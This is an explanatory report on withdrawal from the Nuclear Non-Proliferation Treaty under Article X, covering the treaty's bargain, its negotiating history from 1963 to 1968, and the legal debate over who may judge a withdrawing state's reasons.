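# Withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X

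## What is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what does its exit clause say?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. Nearly every state belongs to it. Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. Only North Korea has announced that it was leaving. It did so in 2003, and the other parties have never agreed on whether it is still a party.

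### The bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states meet that test: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it later builds a bomb. Any of the five could block an amendment to change the date, because Article VIII requires all five to approve it.

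The treaty places heavier duties on non-nuclear-weapon states. Under Article II, they must not receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them. Under Article III, each must conclude an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help a non-nuclear-weapon state get them. Article III does not require these five states to accept safeguards.

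In return for forgoing nuclear weapons, the non-nuclear-weapon states get the commitments in Articles IV and VI. Article IV confirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits them to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

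These promises are much harder to verify than the ban on acquiring weapons, which inspectors can check by measuring whether uranium has gone missing. Nobody can measure good faith, and Article VI sets no deadline. The complaint that the nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the treaty remains as strong as ever. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told those states in 2026 that they were wrong to assume others would uphold non-proliferation while they neglected disarmament, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

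Article IV also makes the exit clause more dangerous. A plant that enriches uranium for reactor fuel can enrich it further for a bomb. A state can therefore lawfully acquire much of what a weapons programme needs while it is a party, under inspection and with foreign help, and then give notice of withdrawal.

The United Nations counts 191 parties to the treaty. Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* explains that this figure includes North Korea, the Holy See and Palestine. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are the only UN members that have never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, most observers believe Israel has them, and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has none.

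### The institutions

The treaty created no court or inspectorate of its own, so it relies mostly on other bodies to carry it out. States declare their nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA, based in Vienna, and its inspectors compare the declarations with what they find. The agency aims to detect within one month if a state has diverted roughly enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon.

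If the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors finds that a state has not complied with its safeguards agreement, the agency's Statute requires the Board to report this to all member states, the UN General Assembly and the UN Security Council. The agency cannot force a state to comply.

The UN Security Council has fifteen members and can order sanctions or authorise force against a threat to the peace under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. It passed two Chapter VII resolutions imposing sanctions on North Korea after the nuclear tests of 2006 and 2009, according to the International Peace Institute's *North Korea and the NPT* (2010). But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto such a resolution, and these are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear-armed.

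The Board reported Iran to the Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt certain nuclear activities, Iran refused, and the Council imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions. On 9 September 2026 the Board reported Iran again, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. This time Russia and China, which can veto Council resolutions, voted against. Council action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

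The depositary governments (the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia) keep the documents by which states join, tell the other parties who has joined, and circulate proposed amendments. The treaty does not give them the power to decide whether a notice of withdrawal is valid.

The parties meet at a Review Conference, normally every five years, to assess how the treaty is working. By custom they adopt conclusions by consensus, so a single party can block them. The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document, and the next will be in 2031. The consensus custom makes it harder to settle the meaning of Article X at these conferences, since any party that wants to keep its own exit easy can refuse to agree.

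### Article X.1, piece by piece

The exit clause is three sentences long. The first gives the right to withdraw and the grounds for doing so, and the next two set out the procedure. *The NPT Withdrawal Clause and its Negotiating History* (Nielsen and Simpson, 2004), a short study written after North Korea announced its withdrawal, lists four conditions for a lawful exit: notice to all parties, notice to the Security Council, a statement of the events behind the withdrawal, and the waiting period. Outsiders can check these procedural conditions fairly easily, but the grounds are harder to assess.

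The clause begins, "Each Party shall in exercising its national sovereignty have the right to withdraw". "Each Party" covers both nuclear-weapon and non-nuclear-weapon states, so the United States could use it as well as Iran. The mention of sovereignty presents withdrawal as a state's own decision. A state needs no one's permission to leave, and the other parties do not vote on it.

Article X.1 lets a state withdraw "if it decides" that the grounds exist. This wording makes the clause self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. How far that discretion goes is debatable. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the decision belongs to the withdrawing state but cannot be arbitrary, and that the Security Council may review and judge the grounds but cannot veto the withdrawal.

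A withdrawing state must decide that "extraordinary events" have occurred. The treaty doesn't define the term or give examples, but the ordinary meaning of the words excludes some things. A standing grievance, or a change of government that brings in a political party hostile to the treaty, is hard to describe as an extraordinary event.

The events must also be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty". This is the main limit on the grounds for withdrawal, and how much it excludes depends on how one reads the rest of the treaty. On a narrow reading, the subject matter is the spread of nuclear weapons, so a neighbour's secret bomb programme would qualify but a trade embargo would not. The preamble supports a wider reading, since it also refers to disarmament, easing international tension, and the duty of states under the UN Charter to refrain from the threat or use of force. A state that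 has suffered a conventional attack on its nuclear plants could make a respectable case under either reading. Whether a threat with no nuclear element qualifies may depend on which reading is adopted.

The clause then requires that the events "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". "Supreme" sets a high bar, presumably something near national survival, though the text does not define this either. The present perfect "have jeopardized" means that the events must already have happened and put those interests in danger, though the harm itself may still lie ahead. A state that only expects such events in a few years does not meet this requirement as written.

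Article X is clearer about procedure. The departing state must give notice "to all other parties to the Treaty and to the United Nations Security Council". A speech, a press release or a letter to one depositary would not meet this requirement. Article X does not give the Council power to approve or refuse the withdrawal. If the Council acts, it does so under its powers in the UN Charter.

The notice must come "three months in advance". Until the three months have passed, the state remains bound by the treaty and may neither build a weapon nor turn inspectors away. The delay gives other governments time to bargain with the state or threaten it, but a country that already holds highly enriched uranium may need less than three months to turn it into the core of a bomb. This is why the IAEA has a one-month goal for detecting the diversion of such material. The clause contains no rule on whether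 a state may suspend its notice partway through and restart the countdown later, an omission that became important in North Korea's case.

Finally, the notice must include a statement of the events that the state "regards as having jeopardized its supreme interests". The word "regards" again leaves the judgement to the state. The requirement still has some force because the government must commit itself in writing to particular events, and others can then dispute the facts or offer a remedy. The negotiators took most of Article X.1 from the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests above ground, but this requirement was new. Nielsen and Simpson consider it uncertain what would happen if a state left without following the procedure, and presume that the Security Council would decide.

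The second paragraph of Article X left the treaty's duration to be decided after 25 years. On 11 May 1995, the parties decided that the treaty should continue indefinitely, so no party can now wait for it to expire.

### What ends when a withdrawal takes effect

Under the general law of treaties, set out in the 1969 Vienna Convention, a state no longer has to perform a treaty from the day its withdrawal takes effect. Article X does not list the duties that end. For a non-nuclear-weapon state, the most important are the Article II ban on making or acquiring nuclear weapons and the Article III duty to accept safeguards. The standard safeguards agreement with the IAEA lasts only as long as the state is a party to the NPT, so it normally ends on the same day. A nuclear-weapon state that withdrew would no longer be bound by its Article I duty not to pass weapons on. Either kind of state would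 also be free of the Article VI duty to negotiate, and would lose its claim to peaceful nuclear cooperation under Article IV.

A state that withdraws from the treaty still has legal obligations. The law of treaties preserves obligations and legal situations that arose before the exit, so the state remains responsible for any earlier breach. It also remains bound by its other treaties, including any regional agreement that bans nuclear weapons, unless it leaves those too. Security Council resolutions still bind it because their authority comes from the UN Charter.

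The remaining parties still have duties regarding a state that has left the treaty. Article I forbids nuclear-weapon states from helping "any non-nuclear-weapon State" acquire nuclear weapons, and Article III forbids all parties from supplying such a state with nuclear material or specialised equipment unless safeguards apply. Neither article limits the term "non-nuclear-weapon State" to members of the treaty. A country that left and then tested a weapon would still be a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty's definition, so parties would still have to require safeguards on what they supplied to it.

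### Leaving, breaching, suspending, never joining

A state can defy the treaty's rules for years without withdrawing. Iran has done so, and events there are easy to mistake for a withdrawal.

The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records the Board's finding on 12 June 2025 that Iran's "many failures to uphold its obligations" amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned old questions about undeclared nuclear material. The Board then put off telling the Security Council for more than a year to give Iran time to change course, according to a joint statement by four Western governments, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Iran remained a party to the treaty throughout, because the treaty has no procedure for expelling a member and a state that breaches an obligation is still bound by it.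 Iran attended the 2026 Review Conference, where the United States blamed it for preventing consensus.

Suspending cooperation with the IAEA is different from withdrawing from the treaty. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the day after the Board's finding, the United States joined in, and the IAEA pulled its inspectors out for their safety. On 2 July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A day later its foreign minister said Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement, as reported in The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

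The IAEA's director general wrote to Iran that August that it could not suspend implementation of the agreement under any circumstances. In November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. Iran answers that the attacks made normal inspections impossible and that the inspectors' findings could guide new attacks. That argument is about how a party should perform its duties, so it assumes that Iran still has them.

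To withdraw, Iran would have to give notice under Article X, and it had not done so by late November 2026. Several exit bills were ready and awaiting a decision by the authorities, an Iranian deputy said in *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Passing a bill would not start the three-month notice period, which begins only when Iran notifies the other parties and the Security Council. This matters for a state that wants a bomb, because Article II forbids it to make one until it has validly withdrawn.

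India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, so they have nothing to withdraw from and their arsenals do not breach it. A state that withdraws is in much the same position under the NPT, except that it may have built its reactors and trained its engineers with help it received as a party. It also remains responsible for any breaches it committed before leaving.

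## Why was the clause worded this way?

Most of Article X.1 is older than the NPT. American, British and Soviet negotiators wrote the core of it in Moscow in July 1963 for the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The Americans were thinking of China, which had no bomb yet and was unlikely to join. The NPT's drafters kept the wording, added two requirements, and rejected every change to it that other governments proposed.

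### A week in Moscow

Britain and the United States came to the talks with a draft from August 1962 that listed the permissible grounds for leaving. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker, 1980), the fullest history of the negotiations, describes these grounds. A party could leave if another party broke its obligations, or if a state outside the treaty set off nuclear explosions that might jeopardize the leaving party's national security. It could also leave over untraceable explosions that would have met either condition. A conference of the parties would examine its reasons.

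The Americans needed an exit clause because the treaty had to win 67 votes in the US Senate. According to Bunn and Timerbaev's *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005), some senators might insist on a right to resume testing if China began to test. George Bunn had negotiated the NPT for the United States and Roland Timerbaev for the Soviet Union.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, wanted no exit clause. Averell Harriman, the head of the American delegation, reported to Washington in *Telegram 186 from Moscow, July 17* that Gromyko accepted that any state could imagine situations that might drive it out, but thought dwelling on them in the text would make a bad impression on the public. Lord Hailsham, the British negotiator, agreed that it was hard to talk about divorce when entering a marriage, but pointed out that both sides already had conditions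 in mind. Moscow had said it would reconsider if France went on testing, and Washington felt the same about China. Hailsham argued that without a clause, a party might leave with no warning.

Gromyko also objected on legal grounds. The Soviets held that every state had an inherent right to disregard a treaty that ran against its supreme interests, so a clause granting the right might imply that it did not otherwise exist. In *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, suggested that Harriman answer by distinguishing the power to abandon a treaty, which a state always had, from a right to withdraw. A state had that right only if another party broke the treaty, international law recognised an exception, or the treaty itself provided for withdrawal.

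On 17 July the Americans proposed a softer draft and offered in exchange to drop an article allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. *Telegram 183 from Moscow, July 18* gives the text. A party could leave only if another party had failed to observe the treaty or if some other state had done what the treaty forbade. It would have to consult the others, give at least 60 days' notice, and do so within 120 days of the event. Harriman later explained that the time limit would stop a state from citing something in the distant past to justify leaving. Article X has no such limit on how old the events may be.

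Gromyko replied with his own clause, which treated withdrawal as an exercise of sovereignty and allowed it in any "extraordinary circumstances". George Ball, Rusk's deputy, thought this would sink the treaty. He said at a White House meeting, summarised in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18*, that senators would conclude the commitment meant nothing. He added that the Soviet Union had given much the same justification when it resumed testing in 1961.

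Harriman asked Gromyko to replace "extraordinary circumstances" with a reference to nuclear explosions. Gromyko refused because he did not want to single out any possible violator. Hailsham asked whether he would object to any mention of a nuclear event, even one that implied no violation. "Yes, indeed!" Gromyko answered, according to the State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. Bunn and Timerbaev explain that he did not want to hint to China that the parties were thinking about its future actions. But he also told Harriman and Hailsham that broader language would cover explosions, and that "all of us would understand that this is what is referred to". The three governments therefore chose vague wording for the test ban even though they had a fairly specific event in mind.

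The next day Gromyko offered to add "related to the contents of the treaty" (State Department, *Telegram 239 from Moscow, July 20*). This gave the Americans the link to testing they needed for the Senate without mentioning China. Two days later Harriman proposed keeping the Russian text and improving only the English, replacing "contents" with "subject matter" and "extraordinary circumstances" with "extraordinary events" (State Department, *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*). Shaker credits the United States with the compromise, but the telegrams show that Gromyko proposed the limiting phrase and Harriman changed only its English wording.

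The NPT's Russian text, which is as authoritative as the English, still has the word for "circumstances" rather than "events". A circumstance can last for years, while an event happens on a particular date, so a state that wanted to leave over a long-standing threat would find the Russian version easier to use.

The phrase "supreme interests" replaced the "national security" of the 1962 draft. Shaker reports a suggestion that it came from a December 1962 agreement between John F. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, under which Britain would commit certain forces to NATO except where its "supreme national interests" were at stake. The opening words about "national sovereignty" were a concession to the Soviet legal theory. Adrian Fisher, an American disarmament negotiator who was in Moscow, later wrote that each side could find its own theory in the finished clause, since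 the Americans could say that the treaty granted the right to leave and the Soviets could say that it merely recognised one.

### Two additions for the NPT

Countries negotiated the NPT mainly in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, co-chaired by the United States and the Soviet Union. The first American draft, of 17 August 1965, copied the test-ban clause and added that a withdrawing country must also notify the UN Security Council and state the extraordinary events behind its decision. The Soviet draft of the following month had the test-ban clause without these additions. When the two governments submitted identical drafts in August 1967, they used the American version of the clause.

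The American delegate explained in 1965 that the additions would put "an additional brake on hasty withdrawal action" without limiting the basic right to withdraw. They would also give other governments a chance to persuade the state to stay. The conference of parties in the 1962 draft had much the same purpose, and the NPT's drafters gave part of that conference's role to the Security Council.

Brazil wanted departing states to notify only the depositary governments, not the Security Council as well. It objected in February 1968 that the UN Charter made the Council responsible for peace and security but gave it no role in withdrawal from treaties. It also thought it strange that a state should have to justify itself to a body when some of that body's members might not have joined the NPT. France, a permanent member, stayed out until 1992. The Americans answered that the Council could discuss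 anything that affected international peace, whether or not all its members were directly involved.

Romania proposed deleting the other addition, the statement of reasons, arguing that the test ban treaty required none and that the contents of a notice were a matter for the government concerned. The American delegate replied that withdrawal would be so serious that the other parties had a legitimate interest in knowing the reasons. Only Brazil gave Romania much support in Geneva, though Cuba later complained at the UN General Assembly that forcing a state to explain its withdrawal infringed its sovereignty.

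On 12 March 1968 the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, gave the fullest defence of requiring both notice and reasons. He said the Security Council needed them to do its work under the Charter, and he cited precedents in the Latin American treaty banning nuclear weapons and in the IAEA's Statute. He said the other parties should hear the reasons only from the departing state itself. He also thought that having to give reasons would restrain a government, because it would have to consider how world opinion would regard them. Moscow's position had changed since 1963, when Gromyko had not wanted a withdrawal clause at all. Neither Roshchin nor the Americans said what should happen if the Council found the reasons inadequate, and lawyers still dispute who may judge them.

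### What other governments asked for

Several governments thought the clause made withdrawal too easy. Ghana called it a loophole and found it odd in a treaty that was supposed to make states feel secure, and Tanzania feared that states would abuse it. Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, made the most precise case, arguing from 1966 that withdrawal should not be "a matter of absolute discretionary power". It wanted a state to be able to leave only if another party broke or failed to apply the treaty, or if a third state was supplying nuclear weapons.

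Bunn and Timerbaev cite Egypt's statement as agreement with the American and Soviet wording, but that is hard to reconcile with the clause itself. Egypt wanted a short list of objective grounds for withdrawal, much as the Americans had in 1962. The clause instead uses the words "if it decides" and lists no grounds. Egypt was still warning in February 1968 that the treaty would lose its credibility if withdrawal were unrestricted, but the drafters did not adopt the limits Egypt wanted.

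In October 1967, Burma suggested that failure to carry out the disarmament article in good faith should count as a ground for withdrawal. The suggestion was not adopted. Sweden reached a similar result without changing the text. Its delegate said that if a Review Conference showed that the nuclear-weapon states had blatantly disregarded the treaty's disarmament aims, parties might come to regard that as an extraordinary event. Nothing in the final wording rules out this interpretation.

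Brazil and Nigeria wanted broader grounds for withdrawal, and both submitted formal amendments. Brazil's would have let a party leave if circumstances related to the treaty's subject matter "have arisen or may arise" and "may affect" its supreme interest, so a government could have withdrawn over events it only feared. Poland and the United States objected that withdrawal would no longer depend on verifiable facts and could rest on arbitrary hypotheses. Brazil reintroduced the amendment in February 1968, and it failed again. This dispute is the best evidence in the negotiations that the past tense of "have jeopardized" was deliberate, which matters for any state that wants to withdraw over a future danger, such as AI-enabled domination.

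Nigeria's first proposal, in November 1967, kept the "extraordinary events" ground and added two others. A party could also leave if others were frustrating the treaty's aims, or if some state's refusal to join upset the "existing or potential balance of power" in the party's region and so threatened the party's security. Canada replied that governments would disagree about what counted as frustrating the treaty's aims. It also feared that a state worried about a neighbour outside the treaty might put off ratifying.

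Nigeria dropped the proposal and made another in March 1968. The new version would also have allowed withdrawal over "important international developments" that were "likely to jeopardize" a party's national interests. This would have lowered the standard, because the harm only had to be probable and the interests no longer had to be supreme. But the Geneva committee was about to adjourn, and the General Assembly hardly discussed the proposal that spring. Its failure is therefore weaker evidence of what governments intended than the failure of Brazil's proposal, which other delegations had answered on the merits.

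### Why Italy and West Germany mattered

Both countries had the industry to build nuclear weapons, and both relied on extended deterrence, the American promise to defend them with nuclear weapons if necessary. A treaty without them would have achieved much less. Nielsen and Simpson, drawing on an earlier study that Bunn co-wrote, list three concerns. The two countries wanted to keep open the possibility of a nuclear force under a future European institution, they did not want to promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and they feared a permanent division between nuclear haves, who promised little, and have-nots.

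The early American and Soviet drafts would have made the treaty indefinite. The Italian delegate in Geneva compared this to locking future generations in "an iron corset" that might burst. Italy proposed a fixed term, later set at 25 years, which would renew automatically except for governments that gave six months' notice. Italy believed the prospect of departures at the end of each term would press the nuclear-weapon states to disarm. West Germany reportedly wanted only five or ten years.

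Canada objected to the Italian plan because a state could leave at the end of a term without explaining itself to the Security Council. William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, told the Senate that any deadline would tempt states to consider acquiring nuclear weapons as soon as it passed. The compromise was a conference after 25 years that could extend the treaty but not end it. The withdrawal clause was part of the same bargain, and gave governments that disliked an open-ended promise a way out if their situation changed drastically. Italy and West Germany were thinking in particular of the end of NATO.

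When Rusk testified to the Senate on the NPT in 1968, he named the dissolution of NATO as a possible ground for withdrawal. NATO could dissolve without any party breaking the NPT or any state acquiring or testing a weapon. Its dissolution would relate to the treaty's subject matter only because allies had given up nuclear weapons in reliance on another state's. If Rusk was right, the subject matter includes the security arrangements that made it safe for a state to renounce the bomb.

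Rusk's other example was war. He said that a general war between the nuclear powers would automatically suspend or end treaties of this kind, so nobody would need to give notice. A local war involving no nuclear-weapon state would not automatically release the combatants, but one of them might invoke the withdrawal article. Under that reading, a conventional war could count as an extraordinary event, although Rusk did not say how serious it would have to be.

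One government made these statements to its own legislature while trying to get the treaty ratified, and no other party had to accept them. The ground for withdrawal that American officials mentioned most often was much narrower. It was a violation of the treaty by another party.

### The limits that nobody fixed

The drafters chose not to define "extraordinary events". When Rusk discussed the same phrase in the test ban with senators in 1963, he told them it was not desirable to find its exact boundaries in advance. "This flexibility was something which we wanted and which the other side also wanted", he said. That was only partly true, since Harriman had spent much of the Moscow talks asking for a narrower clause. By 1965, though, both governments were content with the phrase, and during the NPT talks they offered examples but no agreed interpretation.

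The phrase also lost some of its meaning when it moved from the test ban treaty to the NPT. In 1963 Gromyko could say that everyone understood it to mean nuclear explosions. The NPT covers much more than nuclear tests, and nobody in Geneva restored the narrower meaning.

Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the negotiators had in mind withdrawals prompted by a violation or by the acts of a state outside the treaty, and gave little thought to withdrawals with neither cause. Rusk's remarks about NATO are a partial exception. Near the end of the talks, American officials also warned that a party could legally reach "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave (National Security Archive, *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, 2008), but the negotiators did not change the clause.

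The law of treaties lets lawyers consult a negotiating history to confirm what a text means or to resolve an ambiguity, but the history of Article X resolves only some of the clause's ambiguities. It supports reading "have jeopardized" as a real limit, and it shows that the governments required notice and a statement of reasons in order to slow a withdrawing state down. It gives no test for telling a genuine extraordinary event from a pretext. Shaker concluded in 1980 that the only limits on a state withdrawing in bad faith would be the reactions of the other parties and the Security Council's consideration of its reasons.

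## Who decides whether a state's reasons are good enough?

Article X does not appoint a court or committee to rule on a withdrawing state's reasons, and lawyers disagree about who, if anyone, may do so. The most permissive view is that only the state itself may judge them. Many lawyers accept this but add that the state must judge honestly and have facts to support its decision. The former negotiators Bunn and Timerbaev argued that the UN Security Council may also judge the reasons, and may stop a state from leaving if its exit would threaten the peace.

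### The state as sole judge

Joyner (2012), in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, argues from the wording of the clause that a withdrawing state judges its own reasons. The words "if it decides" come before all the criteria, so he takes them to cover every one, including whether the events relate to the treaty's subject matter. He finds nothing in the negotiating history that contradicts this reading. He concludes that other governments and the Security Council may criticise a state's decision but cannot veto or overrule it.

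In *Going, Going, Gone?*, a study of Iran's possible grounds for leaving the NPT, Evans (2021) writes that most academic lawyers agree that the withdrawing state decides whether the conditions for withdrawal exist. Joyner also cites the United States' 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement with Moscow that limited missile defences. The withdrawal clause was nearly identical, and no state argued that the American reasons failed its test. Bunn and Timerbaev answer that the missile treaty did not require notice to the Security Council, so it is weak evidence about the NPT.

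Joyner thinks that even a defective notice is enough for a state to leave the treaty. He follows Masahiko Asada, a Japanese international lawyer, who argued in 2004 that a state which breaks the notice rules may owe reparation but still leaves. Asada compared these rules to Article 51 of the UN Charter, which requires a state acting in self-defence to report to the Security Council. States usually fail to report, and Asada doubted that that failure alone makes their self-defence unlawful.

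The comparison has a weakness. Article 51 calls self-defence an "inherent" right, which states had before the Charter existed. In 1963 the Americans and Soviets could not agree on whether states also have an inherent right to leave treaties. If the right to leave comes from the treaty, as Washington held then, a state can hardly claim it while ignoring the treaty's conditions for withdrawal.

A bigger difficulty is that much of the clause has no effect if the withdrawing state is the sole judge of its reasons. The negotiators could have let any party leave on three months' notice without giving grounds. Instead they set conditions, and they rejected Brazil's attempt to loosen them. They would have had little reason to argue over the grounds if each state could later decide that anything met them. *Interpreting the Withdrawal Clause in Arms Control Treaties* (Cohn, 1989) quotes the lawyer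 Egon Schwelb, who accepted that states interpret such clauses for themselves but thought the parties could not have intended "the anarchic idea of the unfettered right" of a state to free itself from a treaty.

Joyner argues that a state must apply the criteria in good faith, which he defines as sincerity and the absence of "pretext or subterfuge". So he does not defend a right to leave for any reason at all.

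The United States did not claim that a state may withdraw for any reason, although critics have read its position that way. Sally Horn, a State Department official, told the 2005 Review Conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev took this to mean that a state could leave "apparently for any reason", and objected that Washington had taken a different position when it negotiated the treaty. But Horn (2005), in *NPT Article X*, also spoke of the clause's "requirements" and wanted the Security Council to examine the events a departing state cited. Cirincione (2005), in *No Easy Out*, welcomed her speech as a proposal for tougher penalties on states that leave.

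The United States made its position clearer in a 2007 working paper quoted by Joyner. The paper said that the NPT "conveys no power to stop withdrawal from taking effect", even if other governments think the reasons frivolous or improper. In the NPT Review Conference's *Addressing Withdrawal from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), 39 governments, including all five nuclear-weapon states, affirmed a sovereign right to withdraw and added that a state must exercise it in accordance with Article X.1. They did not propose anyone to check whether a state had complied.

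### Good faith and the duty to give reasons

Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. In 1991, Natalino Ronzitti, an Italian international lawyer, applied this rule to withdrawal from arms control treaties. Nielsen and Simpson quote his view that the withdrawing party makes the judgement on extraordinary events, but that this judgement is "tempered by the criterion of good faith".

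Anthony Aust, a British treaty lawyer, agreed that "if it decides" gives the state discretion. But he concluded that the state still needs grounds for its decision, because the clause also requires it to describe the extraordinary events. Evans quotes him as saying that the state must explain its "factual grounds".

Sincerity and factual grounds are different tests. A government that believes a forged report about a neighbour's bomb programme passes Joyner's test because it is sincere, but it may fail Aust's because the programme does not exist. A government that decided years ago to build a bomb, then waited for a suitable crisis, has the opposite problem, because the events it can cite are real but are not why it is leaving.

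Other governments would have to infer a state's good faith from its conduct. Secret weapons work before the withdrawal notice would count heavily against it, as would a refusal to discuss any remedy for the events it complains of. Nielsen and Simpson suggest that the duty to give reasons puts the burden of proof on the withdrawing state. Evans thinks other governments are more likely to accept reasonable grounds based on past events than on possible future ones.

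Nobody has clear authority to enforce the good-faith limit. The German lawyer Christian Tomuschat wrote that there was "hardly any legal remedy" against North Korea's 1993 decision to withdraw. Guido den Dekker and Tom Coppen, two specialists in arms control law whom Evans cites, think good faith makes a subjective clause only slightly more objective.

The NPT has no clause referring disputes to the International Court of Justice, so another party could sue there only if the withdrawing state had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in some other way. The UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could ask the Court for an advisory opinion, but the opinion would not be binding.

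The legal effect of withdrawing in bad faith is also unclear. The withdrawal might be void, leaving the state bound by the treaty, or it might take effect but leave the state liable for abusing its right. Joyner's view that nobody can overrule the state points to the second outcome. Either way, a finding of bad faith would give other governments a legal argument for refusing to recognise the exit or for penalising the state.

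### The Security Council as judge

Bunn and Timerbaev start from the rule that a party may leave a treaty only as the treaty provides or with every party's consent. If any party objects, the departing state must meet the terms of Article X, which include a standard for its reasons. Because the state must send those reasons to the Security Council and the other parties, Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the recipients may judge whether the reasons meet the standard. Since the UN Charter gives the Council authority over threats to the peace, they conclude that it may delay, prevent, or set conditions on a withdrawal that could produce such a threat.

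They argue that the Council may find a state's reasons inadequate, but that whether it should act depends on whether the exit might threaten the peace. If it would not, they ask only that the state's nuclear facilities stay under safeguards and in peaceful use.

Bunn took a harder line in *NPT Withdrawal*, another 2005 article, written with the American lawyer John Rhinelander. They argue that under the clause itself every party consents to Council action, including the party that is leaving. In their view, the Council could forbid the withdrawal or attach conditions, such as inspections to look for earlier violations. It could even authorise force to stop the state from doing what the treaty would have banned.

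The argument in both articles is weak where it moves from a state's duty to give notice to the Security Council's power to judge its reasons. A duty to inform the Council does not by itself give the Council a right to refuse the withdrawal, and Evans finds no such right elsewhere in the NPT. The drafters said they wanted to slow a hasty withdrawal, and the notice can do that without a power of refusal.

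Bunn's two articles also conflict on the withdrawal clause in the 1963 test ban treaty. He wrote with Timerbaev that the clause limited the reasons for which a party could leave, but with Rhinelander that it was meant to give parties an unconditional right to leave once they gave notice. The test ban treaty and the NPT both use the words "if it decides" and "extraordinary events." If that wording gave states an unconditional right to leave in 1963, only the NPT's new rules about notice could have removed it in 1968, and a procedural requirement is a weak basis for concluding that they did.

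Christopher Ford, a former US official, raises a moral objection to restricting withdrawal in New Paradigms Forum's *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT*. He imagines a nearly defenceless American ally that faces conquest by Russia or China after US security guarantees collapse. Ford would find it hard to tell that country to sacrifice its existence for non-proliferation. If Bunn and Rhinelander are right, the Security Council could forbid the country to leave, and the state threatening it would have a vote on that decision.

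Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Council may review a state's grounds for withdrawal but may not veto the withdrawal. This reading fits the text and the drafting record best. It explains why the notice goes to the Council without assuming a power of refusal that the negotiators never wrote down.

### What the Vienna Convention adds

The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention, but lawyers generally regard its main rules as customary law that binds all states.

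Bunn and Timerbaev start from Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a party withdraw from a treaty in conformity with the treaty's provisions, or at any time with the consent of all the parties. This supports the view that a state must meet the conditions in Article X to withdraw. It does not settle who judges whether they are met, because Article X itself allows a state to withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

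Article 56 covers treaties that have no exit clause. A party may leave such a treaty only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and must give twelve months' notice. The NPT has an exit clause, so a state cannot use Article 56 to claim an implied right to leave on easier terms.

Article 60 deals with material breach, which includes violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. If one party to a multilateral treaty commits such a breach, a party specially affected by it may suspend the treaty between the two of them. If the breach radically changes every party's position, as a secret bomb programme might under the NPT, any party except the violator may suspend the treaty for itself. Termination requires the unanimous agreement of the other parties. A state acting alone under Article 60 can therefore only suspend the treaty,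 and in the meantime it must not obstruct the treaty's return to operation, which would be hard to reconcile with building a bomb.

Article 62 allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances, but the tests are strict. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the earlier circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations that remain. A state cannot rely on a change that its own breach caused. Article X is easier to satisfy. Evans points out that governments negotiating the NPT discussed violations as a ground for withdrawal, so Article X must cover some events that they foresaw.

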